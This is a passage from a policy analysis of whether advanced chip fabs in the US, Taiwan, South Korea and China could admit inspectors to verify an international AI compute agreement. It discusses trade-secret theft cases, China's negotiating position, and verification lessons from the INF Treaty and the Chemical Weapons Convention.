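| Kim | Head of the first development team | Seven years in February 2025, cut to six on appeal; six years and four months at a retrial in April 2026 |
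| Jeon | Equipment investment | Seven years in April 2026; cut to five on 22 October 2026 |
| Yang and several team leaders | Second development team | On trial as of October 2026 |
| Park | Process engineer | A fugitive in China and the subject of an Interpol notice |

CXMT did not immediately respond to requests for comment after Kim's retrial. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Jeon said in a written statement that CXMT's chief executive at the time had demanded Samsung's recipes from Korean staff in late 2016 and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. In August, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reported a smaller case, in which the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a job.

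Micron's dispute with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned one, turned out differently. According to Son and colleagues, an employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary downloaded about 900 confidential files before moving to UMC, which tried to use them to develop DRAM with Jinhua. American prosecutors charged both companies in 2018. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. Micron had settled its own claims against UMC in 2021 and against Jinhua in 2023.

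In October 2018, long before the verdict, the United States stopped American companies from supplying Jinhua with machines, and Jinhua's DRAM project stalled. CXMT kept buying foreign machines and now has 9 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue. The comparison is rough, because CXMT also had more money and more experienced staff, but it suggests that know-how is much less useful without the machines. An American official could conclude that inspections would be tolerable as long as the controls on machines stayed in place. But Beijing might want the same agreement to relax those controls, and if it did, the know-how would matter more.

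### How far the theft cases apply to inspectors

In one respect, inspectors pose less danger than the leaks from TSMC, Samsung and Micron suggest, because employees and former employees were at the centre of those leaks. They had years of access and knew which files mattered, and Chen had friends who would open them for him. Inspectors would have hours or days, probably with an escort, and the fab's staff would be wary of them from the start.

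They may also understate it because inspectors would be harder to punish. The police could arrest Chen because he was in Taiwan, and the prospect of ten years in prison presumably deters others. International inspectors often have immunity for their official acts, and a Chinese inspector would afterwards go home to China, where Park has so far stayed out of reach. An intelligence service could also choose the inspectors and tell them what to look for. There is no publicly known case of an arms inspector stealing a chipmaker's secrets, but no arms inspectorate has worked in an advanced fab. Companies in other industries have had similar fears. Pfizer, for example, objected after Russian officials visited its American sites in the 1990s.

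### The American data request of 2021

During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the industry for some of the information that a chip inspectorate would want. It sent a questionnaire on 23 September, with answers due by 8 November. The department wanted sales figures, inventories, and the names of the largest customers and their share of sales, according to Daum's *Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*. It also asked about backlogs, delivery times, plans to raise output and the top customers for each product, Taipei Times (2021) reported.

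Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that the White House might use the Defense Production Act or other tools to compel them, according to The Japan Times (2021). The Act gives the president wide powers over American industry, but it was less clear how far it could have reached Korean or Taiwanese companies.

TSMC answered by the deadline and said it had disclosed no confidential customer information, according to Taipei Times (2021). South Korea's finance ministry said its companies were preparing a "voluntary submission" and had been negotiating with Washington over how much to include. Two sources told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to leave out detailed information, and the agency reported industry concern about trade secrets. In all, more than 30 companies responded but withheld what they considered sensitive, according to *Companies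 respond to US chip survey but withhold key data* (Zhu, 2021) in China Daily. The newspaper is state-owned and had an interest in showing resistance to American demands, but its account agrees with the others.

The companies resisted the questionnaire even though it covered commercial information rather than process recipes. TSMC's objection concerned its customers. That would be a problem for a compute agreement, because inspectors could hardly catch another diversion like the Sophgo order without knowing who the customers were.

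The companies also have reasons to be wary of the United States. Micron competes with Samsung and SK Hynix, and Samsung guards its secrets from Micron as well as from CXMT. In 2023 a South Korean court, at Samsung's request, barred one of its former DRAM researchers from joining Micron, according to the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. TSMC competes with Intel, in which the American government bought a stake of about 10 per cent in August 2025. Some Asian chipmakers might therefore object to American inspectors almost as much as to Chinese ones.

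Inspectors would probably get more customer information from chipmakers than Raimondo did in 2021 if a compute agreement gave the inspectors legal powers and its parties were willing to penalise a fab that refused. Raimondo's department wanted to understand a shortage, and a company that left a question blank broke no law. In the Huawei case, where TSMC could have lost access to American technology by staying silent, it approached the same department on its own initiative.

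### What the firms and governments would probably say

TSMC says it has a "zero-tolerance policy" towards anything that compromises its trade secrets, according to Chan. The Seoul High Court called the leak to CXMT a serious threat to South Korea's industrial competitiveness, and the judge in the TSMC case said Chen had endangered Taiwan's economic security. All three were talking about theft, and a company can hold these views and still accept inspectors if it trusts the limits on what they see.

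Chipmakers already let many outsiders into their fabs. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron install and repair machines in advanced fabs because production would stop without them. Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their largest plants in China, with Chinese staff, although they do not make HBM there. Chipmakers have accepted some exposure where it was profitable and they could choose which technology to expose. Inspections would not bring a chipmaker any orders, and the MIRI draft would not let it keep inspectors away from its newest lines.

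SK Hynix would probably be among the firmest opponents. The Korea Times reported that it earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of almost 80 per cent. Much of that profit depends on memory that CXMT would like to make. TSMC has a larger technical lead over SMIC and might worry more about its customers' secrets than its own. Micron would share SK Hynix's worries about HBM, and its dispute with UMC and Jinhua gives it a particular reason to distrust visitors with links to a Chinese competitor.

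The governments have more to gain than the companies do. Washington would learn how many chips SMIC makes, which would not benefit TSMC's shareholders. Seoul and Taipei have less use for that count, and both treat advanced chipmaking as a matter of national security. They would probably want something in return for opening the fabs, such as a seat on the inspectorate or compensation for leaks. Washington has not said what it would offer them or whether it would pressure them to agree.

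## China's case for equal access or none

SMIC has process secrets to protect, as TSMC does, but Beijing has a further reason to keep foreign inspectors out. If an inspector reported which machines SMIC uses, the United States could use that information to decide which suppliers to cut off next. TSMC's suppliers would go on selling to it after a similar report.

Chinese officials and scholars have said a good deal about American proposals to limit AI, which they rarely separate from American limits on chips.

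### Limits proposed by the side that is ahead

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He also wanted the US government to keep advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He called for tougher action against smugglers and against Chinese customers who use foreign data centres remotely.

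Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI industry first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing only after the gap had widened, La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reported. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and calling for open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

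Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power.

American officials have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Four years later, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the export controls are mainly about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Beijing sees them in much the same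 way. The China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) described the restrictions on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing as a single "containment strategy".

An equal limit can preserve a lead or shrink it, depending on what it limits. Suppose the United States had 10 million AI chips and China had 2 million. If both stopped making chips, the American advantage would stay at five to one. If an equal cap let each make a million a year, the totals after five years would be 15 million and 7 million, or about two to one, ignoring chips that wore out. A cap in proportion to each country's current output would keep the ratio close to five to one.

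A ban on large training runs, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would by contrast stop American companies from doing what they do now, and the country with more chips would give up more. Beijing's argument is therefore strongest against caps on chip production, which are also the limits fab inspectors would check most directly.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that arms control is the right model. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology make two mistakes. They overlook differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and they picture a rivalry like that between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which other countries hardly matter. The second criticism applies well to the MIRI draft, which has a two-member Council and relies on fabs in countries that would have no vote. Su and Jia still want global cooperation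 on AI safety, so their objection to copying nuclear controls does not rule out other kinds of control.

Others focus on American motives. Analysts at Fudan University found that the proposals in a policy essay by Amodei overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, criticised an American demand in June that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. They wrote that Anthropic, unable to check its users' nationality, withdrew the models worldwide. A Chinese negotiator could cite that episode as evidence that Washington's restrictions were spreading from chips to AI systems.

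### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. China sent its economic planning commission and its industry ministry as well as diplomats, so both sides had officials present who could have discussed chips. But according to the South China Morning Post (2024), American officials had ruled out bargaining over chips, telling reporters beforehand that "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation.

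The Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls anyway and dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four people who attended and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Sullivan, who had sent the American delegation, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap".

The four attendees said the Americans had arrived with high hopes. But Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that American officials said at the time that they expected no concrete agreement.

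Chinese accounts of the meeting are more positive. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished on its website, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". The Chinese delegates said they wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and stated their "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". This confirms that they raised the controls, but the Chinese version presents them as one topic among several. Neither side has published a transcript that would show how much of the day was spent on them.

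Two Chinese academics gave Global Times an explanation for the delegation's behaviour. Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said that the United States tended to turn AI into a weapon to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American hardliners were unlikely to change their attitude. The newspaper also cited a Reuters report from earlier that month that Washington was planning new controls on AI models. The Americans, for their part, complained about China's misuse of AI, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

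Sullivan offered another explanation besides distrust. He thought the risk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials because they were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building systems that match humans at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts this. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had fallen behind without meaning to, and that leaders of its top AI companies openly complained that they had too little computing power.

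The difference matters for fab monitoring because fairer terms might help if distrust was the problem, but if Beijing did not think the danger was real, it had no reason to open a fab on any terms. Indifference looks like a weaker explanation now than it did in 2024. Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July 2026 speech in Shanghai to AI safety, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026).

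Sullivan's remark also needs qualifying, because Beijing did accept one American limit when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this agreement the most significant result of an otherwise modest dialogue. It required no inspections and did not change Chinese access to chips, so Beijing risked little by accepting it.

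In August 2026, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The US government issued new chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### What American officials could learn from Chinese fabs

American export rules depend partly on what a Chinese fab makes. Under the rules of October 2022, an American supplier needed a licence to equip a Chinese plant that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. A supplier that did not know what a plant made could sometimes keep selling to it. If an inspector reported that one production line had crossed the threshold, suppliers would know and might stop selling to the plant.

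Something similar has already happened without inspections. In September 2023 TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Many American officials had not thought SMIC could make such advanced chips in quantity. Reuters later reported that by the end of that year the Commerce Department had written to dozens of American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. Officials had been led to the plant by a single phone, and they would learn much more from regular inspections, including how well the plant was coping without those suppliers.

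American officials could also use production figures to decide which controls to tighten. Suppose SMIC made 240,000 working AI dies a month, enough for 120,000 processors with two dies each. If every processor needed eight stacks of HBM, Huawei would need 960,000 stacks a month. If inspectors at CXMT and other memory plants counted only 300,000, Huawei would have enough memory for just 37,500 processors, and stricter controls on SMIC's lithography would make no immediate difference. An official who saw both figures would tighten controls on the machines that stack and bond memory.

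Equipment lists would be just as useful. Chinese fabs are trying to replace American and Japanese machines with domestic ones, and a list would show where they had succeeded. In December 2024 Washington added 140 companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Many were Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and inspectors inside the fabs linked to Huawei could identify the next companies to add. They might also find foreign parts that had arrived despite the controls, and trace them to the seller by serial number.

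Beijing would have trouble finding a safe number to report. Washington would take a low count as evidence that the controls were working and should stay. If the count were high, some American officials might give up on the controls, but others would look for the gap and close it. While the estimates differ as widely as Jeffrey Kessler's and Bloomberg's did in 2025, nobody in Washington can be sure which policy the facts support. Secrecy is therefore useful to China even where its technology is behind. TSMC would learn little from SMIC's manufacturing process, but the Commerce Department could use SMIC's list of suppliers to tighten the controls.

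The argument has limits, because Washington already knows part of what inspectors would learn. ASML and its American counterparts know which machines they sold to China, and in many cases their engineers have serviced them. Inspectors would mainly add the yields, the performance of Chinese-made machines, and the split of wafers between AI chips and phone processors. But an inspectorate would need those figures for its count, so China could not easily withhold them and still claim to have opened its fabs.

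### What China would want in return

With access to foreign fabs, Beijing could learn how much computing power the United States was adding. Google and Amazon use many of their AI chips in their own data centres and do not publish how many they have, so even a careful reader of company accounts can miss them. Inspectors at TSMC and the three HBM makers could count those chips along with Nvidia's.

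Chinese inspectors might also learn which materials the fabs could not do without. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips, then suspended them for a year the following month. Beijing could target such a threat more precisely if it knew which plants had low stocks. The chipmakers would probably see this as one more reason to keep Chinese inspectors out. Beijing could reply that inspections would let Washington target SMIC's supplies in the same way.

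Chinese officials complain about export controls constantly, and they may well prefer relief from the controls to a right to inspect TSMC.

Relief from export controls would probably tempt Beijing more if it covered lithography machines or equipment for making HBM, rather than finished chips. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). That made about 750,000 chips at most, more than the 600,000 leading processors Huawei was reportedly planning for 2026. Yet an American trade official said in July that very few H200s had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Beijing apparently cared more about building up its own chipmakers than about getting many good foreign chips quickly.

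Those are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make, and the two sides would also worry about who had to act first. China would fear that the United States could restore its controls after inspectors had reported on SMIC, when China could not take the information back. Nvidia said in November that its licensed sales had stopped, which shows how little a Chinese buyer can rely on an American licence. Washington would fear that once an EUV machine was running in Shanghai, China could expel the inspectors and keep the machine, though China would need ASML's parts and engineers to keep it running for long.

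Beijing has reason to ask for equal access even if it mainly wants relief. If the United States broke its promise on machines, China would at least have learned something about American chip supply. China could also drop the demand in exchange for something it wanted more.

Remler warned of this sort of bargain and wanted American negotiators to keep to their own country's interests. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing stresses how far behind it is and wins concessions that Washington later regrets. Some American officials now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. To Beijing, special terms for the weaker party can look like the minimum that fairness requires, particularly when the stronger party has spent four years trying to keep it weak.

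### Micron, Nvidia and Chinese security reviews

Beijing also treats foreign chipmakers as a security matter. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that Micron's products had failed a security review. It told operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms and transport networks, to stop buying them. It cited "serious" risks but did not specify them. Many observers saw the decision as retaliation for American chip controls. That is plausible, because Micron was an American company and Chinese buyers could buy memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or CXMT instead.

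Micron said that about half its sales to companies based in China, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue, were at risk. In 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China because the business had not recovered.

The case gives China an argument for inspecting Micron's factories, since a government that calls a company's chips a security risk can reasonably ask to see how they are made. But it also suggests that Chinese security officials would be suspicious of American visitors to a plant that supplies Huawei.

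A dispute over Nvidia bears more directly on verification. In July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Researchers who work on compute agreements have proposed location checks to track chips after they leave the factory, and Chinese officials presented the same idea as a threat. They were objecting to checks the United States might impose on China alone, so they might judge them differently in an agreement that also covered American data centres. Similar distrust extends to AI software. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it.

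### Would Beijing accept inspectors even on equal terms?

There are good reasons to think China would refuse even equal access. The same rules would hurt SMIC more than TSMC, because the United States restricts SMIC's suppliers and nobody restricts TSMC's in the same way. Even if Chinese inspectors could visit every fab in Tainan, a Chinese official could still conclude that opening SMIC had been a mistake.

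The cooperative side of the Chinese debate has not asked for inspections either. Xiao proposes working together on cyberattacks, the misuse of biology, testing methods and incident reports, starting with emergency contact points between the two governments. She does not propose limits on computing power or inspections of hardware. She also notes that Beijing has not published clear aims for the talks that began in 2026. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), from the same university, called Geneva "a cautious but meaningful step", though admitting foreigners to a fab would be a much larger one.

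China faced a comparable request in 2020, when the Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear arms talks. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to take part as soon as the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China had a few hundred warheads, while the American stockpile was 3,708 when RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, compared the two. Chinese strategists have long argued that a country with a small arsenal needs to keep the number and location of its weapons uncertain, because an enemy that knew them could try to destroy the weapons first. The same reasoning applies to a smaller chip industry under sanctions.

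Beijing admits international inspectors to some chemical and nuclear sites, so it does not object to inspection in principle. It may object more to who the inspectors are. At Geneva its delegates favoured the United Nations, and it has since helped launch a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Some Americans see that body as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains that Japan and South Korea have joined. China might admit staff from a UN agency to a fab that it would never open to American officials. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, so a UN inspectorate seems unlikely while he is president.

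Staying out of talks on AI would hurt China more than staying out of talks on nuclear weapons did. A few hundred warheads can deter an attack by a country with thousands, so Beijing could stay out of the nuclear talks without losing its deterrent. It is much less clear that a few hundred thousand AI chips offer any protection against a country with many millions. Remler said some Chinese researchers had reacted "to the point of despair" to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and some leaders of Chinese AI companies have said they may never catch up. If Xi came to share that view, he might prefer a verified limit on both countries to keeping SMIC's figures secret while American companies pulled further ahead.

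## How much an inspector would have to see

TSMC and SMIC would both find inspectors easier to accept if the inspectors stayed out of the cleanroom, the filtered-air part of a fab where machines process wafers. But the other side would then need to trust a count that inspectors made without going in. Governments could choose among five levels of access, or combine them.

| Access | What it can prove | What it reveals | How a fab could cheat |
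|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation by satellite or electricity use | The fab exists and is running | Its size and power use | Make AI dies while claiming to make phone processors |
| Audited shipping and production records | The fab's figures agree with those of its suppliers and customers | Customers, volumes and often the yield | Keep false records, with a supplier's help |
| Portal monitoring | How many wafers left by the watched exits | Output, and the yield if someone also counts working dies | Mislabel wafers or use another exit |
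| Managed access | Which machines the fab has, and whether a sample of wafers matches the records | Some of the equipment and layout | Hide work in covered areas or between visits |
| Free access to the cleanroom | What each production line is making during the visit | Whatever an expert can learn by looking and asking | Move work elsewhere or alter the electronic records |

### Satellites, invoices and meters

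Outside observation is most useful for finding undeclared fabs. Inspectors at SMIC's gate would learn nothing about a secret plant in another province. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* therefore includes watching for new fab construction.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how an IAEA inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

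Baker also describes how inspectors might track AI chips using methods from nuclear treaties, to show that it could be done rather than to propose a policy. Inspectors would look for secret fabs with satellites, check the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and use challenge inspections where they were still suspicious. Foreign suppliers' sales records will become less useful as Chinese fabs replace foreign machines with domestic ones.

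Auditors would compare a declared fab's records with those of the companies it deals with. If the fab reported processing 10,000 wafers but had bought 12,000 blank ones, they could ask about the other 2,000. The difference might be innocent, since fabs use some wafers only for tests. Matching records could still be false if the fab and its supplier agreed on the same false figure, which would be easier if one government had power over both.

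Baker suggests checking the records with instruments fitted to the chipmaking machines or their power supply. These could reveal more than the inspectors needed. For example, if a meter on a lithography machine counted every exposure, anyone who knew the number of wafers could work out how many times the fab printed each one. At SMIC, that would help show how the company makes advanced chips without EUV.

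### How two counts disclose the yield

Inspectors could work out a fab's yield, one of its most valuable secrets, without ever going inside. Suppose 10,000 wafers leave a fab with 60 possible dies on each, and 390,000 good dies are later shipped to customers. The wafers carried 600,000 dies, so anyone with both counts can calculate that the yield was 65 per cent.

Withholding the number of dies per wafer would not hide the fab's yield, because anyone can estimate that number from the size of a chip on sale. The yield estimate would be rough in any one month, since some good dies go into storage and companies sell some partly defective ones as slower products. But a competitor that received the figures every month could see how quickly the fab was improving.

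An inspectorate could publish combined totals for several fabs instead of figures for each one. If three fabs processed 10,000 such wafers each and shipped 390,000, 330,000 and 270,000 good dies, the total would give an average yield of 55 per cent and hide the differences between them. This would help the three large HBM makers, although each could subtract its own output to find the combined output of the other two. It would do little for TSMC or SMIC, because each makes so much of its side's advanced logic that the total would be close to that company's own figure.

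Alternatively, the inspectorate could tell governments only whether output was below the cap, or whether the numbers of wafers, good dies and destroyed dies agreed within a set margin. The agreement would have to fix these questions in advance, because a government that could keep asking new ones could work out the output. If it learned that output was below 400,000 but not below 380,000, it would know the figure to within 20,000.

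Someone inside the inspectorate would still have the counts. One team could count wafers at the fab and another could count finished chips, with only a few analysts allowed to compare the two. A sealed device might do the comparison instead. British and Norwegian researchers built a similar device for nuclear disarmament. It measures radiation from a closed container and shows inspectors only a green or red light. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the device, and a chip version would need counts that the fab could not falsify.

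Beijing might like pass-or-fail reports because they would keep SMIC's production figures from the officials who write American export controls. Washington would like them less, since SMIC's output is one of the main things it wants to know. Pass-or-fail reports would suit an agreement with a fixed cap better than one that divided production by market share, because governments would need the actual figures to work out the shares.

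### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union used portal monitoring at two missile plants under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could post up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but could not go in, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

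The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

Inspectors had to monitor Votkinsk because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But inspectors could tell them apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

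The Americans could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and X-ray it with a system called CargoScan. According to FAS, CargoScan measured only the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a missile and look inside its opened canister. Anyone hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister could never be sure that the inspectors would not choose that one.

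The United States made no permitted missile that looked like a banned one, but it opened its plant at Magna to Soviet inspectors "for reasons of reciprocity", in the words of the history. The inspectors checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage or declared cargo larger than 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. If, after the treaty's first two years, the Soviet Union went a year without assembling look-alike missiles, both countries would lose the right to monitor the other's plant until assembly resumed.

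The most serious dispute was over CargoScan. It took so long to install that it was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Soviet officials then objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar, and it stayed in a building under American observation for more than a week. On 9 March they announced that they would remove the railcar, and two more missiles left unscanned that day. FAS reports that the Americans did open the first canister and look inside.

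The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The detailed memorandum on portal inspections that the two governments had signed only about two months earlier did not prevent the dispute. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found that settling such disputes often depended more on politics than on technical matters. The most important factor was whether the parties still saw arms control as a way to protect their own security.

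The Soviet hosts also limited what the inspectors could learn by talking to people. According to an American nurse who worked there, 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask permission a day before leaving, and always had an escort. Similar rules near a fab would make it harder for inspectors to befriend engineers and recruit them.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, after the full 13 years. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew, according to the NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. The United States had accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. A manufacturer other than Votkinsk made that missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk's gate would have missed it even if they had still been there.

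### Why a chip is harder to recognise at a gate

Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but AI dies could leave a fab in an ordinary van. The 6,000 chips that could break the MIRI draft's training limit in about two days could be made from only 100 wafers if every die worked. The wafers would fit in four standard shipping boxes and weigh about 13 kilograms without packaging. Inspectors would have to check every delivery vehicle, waste container and large bag. They could not rely on the fab's own guards if the government was cheating.

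A missile's size also shows what it is, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it does. An inspector who opened a box of wafers in clean air could still tell large dies from small ones by the pattern, since a wafer that holds 60 large AI dies can hold several hundred phone processors. But large dies have other uses, and a company can build an AI processor from several small ones, as AMD already does. In either case, inspectors would need the design files or would have to wait until another plant turned the dies into a finished processor.

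Inspectors would also have to be sure where the fab ended. SemiAnalysis described two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. They operate as one fab, but American export rules treat them as separate sites. Inspectors who watched only one building could miss wafers that left through the other.

The number of inspectors would be manageable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. With 30 inspectors at each, as at Votkinsk, the inspectorate would need up to 600 people, plus more for the HBM and packaging plants. Most of the inspectors' difficulties would come from the small size of the chips.

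### Managed access in the chemical industry

Inspectors might have to enter the factory if the counts at the gate did not match the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has the most relevant rules because it lets international inspectors into private factories. China and the United States both belong to it. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that companies are not using civilian plants to make weapons.

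Before the pandemic, the OPCW usually planned 241 industrial inspections a year. It planned 200 for both 2024 and 2025. Most are at plants that make ordinary organic chemicals in large amounts, generally more than 200 tonnes a year. The OPCW has now carried out more than 3,000 industrial inspections. According to Diplomat Magazine, it reached 3,000 with four visits in different regions, all of which found the sites in compliance.

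On a typical visit, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors take a tour, draw up a plan, examine the plant and review its records. At an ordinary plant they normally have no more than 24 hours, and they can come at most twice a year.

The convention's fullest rules on managed access are for challenge inspections. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it denies them access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way.

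In a fab, staff could turn off the screens, cover some areas, and lead inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors could count the lithography machines, compare the rooms with the building plans, and pick 20 wafer carriers for staff to open. If the records listed phone processors and one carrier held AI dies, staff would have to explain the mismatch. Because the covered areas could hide undeclared machines, inspectors would need to be able to choose one of those areas and have staff show them at least that it contained no such machines.

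Chemical inspectors can also test a sample without learning everything in it. Their instrument compares the sample with a database of chemicals relevant to the convention, and has a mode that shows only the matches. A camera in a fab might similarly compare a wafer's pattern with a list of declared designs and report only whether it matched. But the list would need constant updating because Nvidia and Huawei keep producing new designs, and a false entry could let an AI die pass as a phone processor.

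The Chemical Weapons Convention has safeguards for the confidential information inspectors learn. Countries can reject individual inspectors in advance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organisation's head can waive their immunity for a serious breach. A special commission handles disputes between a country and the organisation over leaks. American law adds protections for inspected companies. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a chipmaker under the same rules could not recover its losses from the inspectorate.

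Five years might also be too short, because chip know-how can stay useful for longer than that. CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM seven years after Park copied Samsung's recipe.

There is no public case of an OPCW inspector passing a chemical company's secrets to a competitor, but the organisation has had other security problems. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack the OPCW's network. In 2019 internal documents from the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Syria became public. Those cases concerned weapons investigations, but a database of yields from every advanced fab would attract spies too.

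The good record with companies is encouraging but hard to apply to chips. A company whose secrets leaked might never find out, or might not report it. A plant making 200 tonnes of a common chemical usually has much less to hide than TSMC. No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has used the strictest rules in a real dispute.

OPCW inspectors also have a different job, which is mostly to check what a plant is for, not to account for every tonne it makes. A chip inspectorate would have to keep a running count, which two visits a year could not provide. It would therefore need inspectors at the gates even if it also had managed access indoors. The IAEA relies heavily on equipment for this kind of continuous work. Scher and colleagues cite its use of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could put numbered seals on wafer boxes at a fab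 and check them when the boxes arrived at the packaging plant.

### What free access would add

With free access, inspectors could follow a suspicious batch of wafers from machine to machine and make unannounced return visits. They would have a better chance of catching a fab that labelled AI wafers as phone processors.

Free access would help much less with counting. Production takes so long that a visitor would see unfinished work, not the month's output. To measure output from inside, inspectors would need the fab's production database, which also contains yields and customer orders and may lead them to the process recipes. Baker notes that inspecting chipmaking machines directly might be much more disruptive than inspecting finished chips and raise stronger worries about secrecy. A government would have trouble justifying free access to every fab when managed access could find most undeclared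 machines and a gate would give a better count.

### Could inspectors stay out of the fabs altogether?

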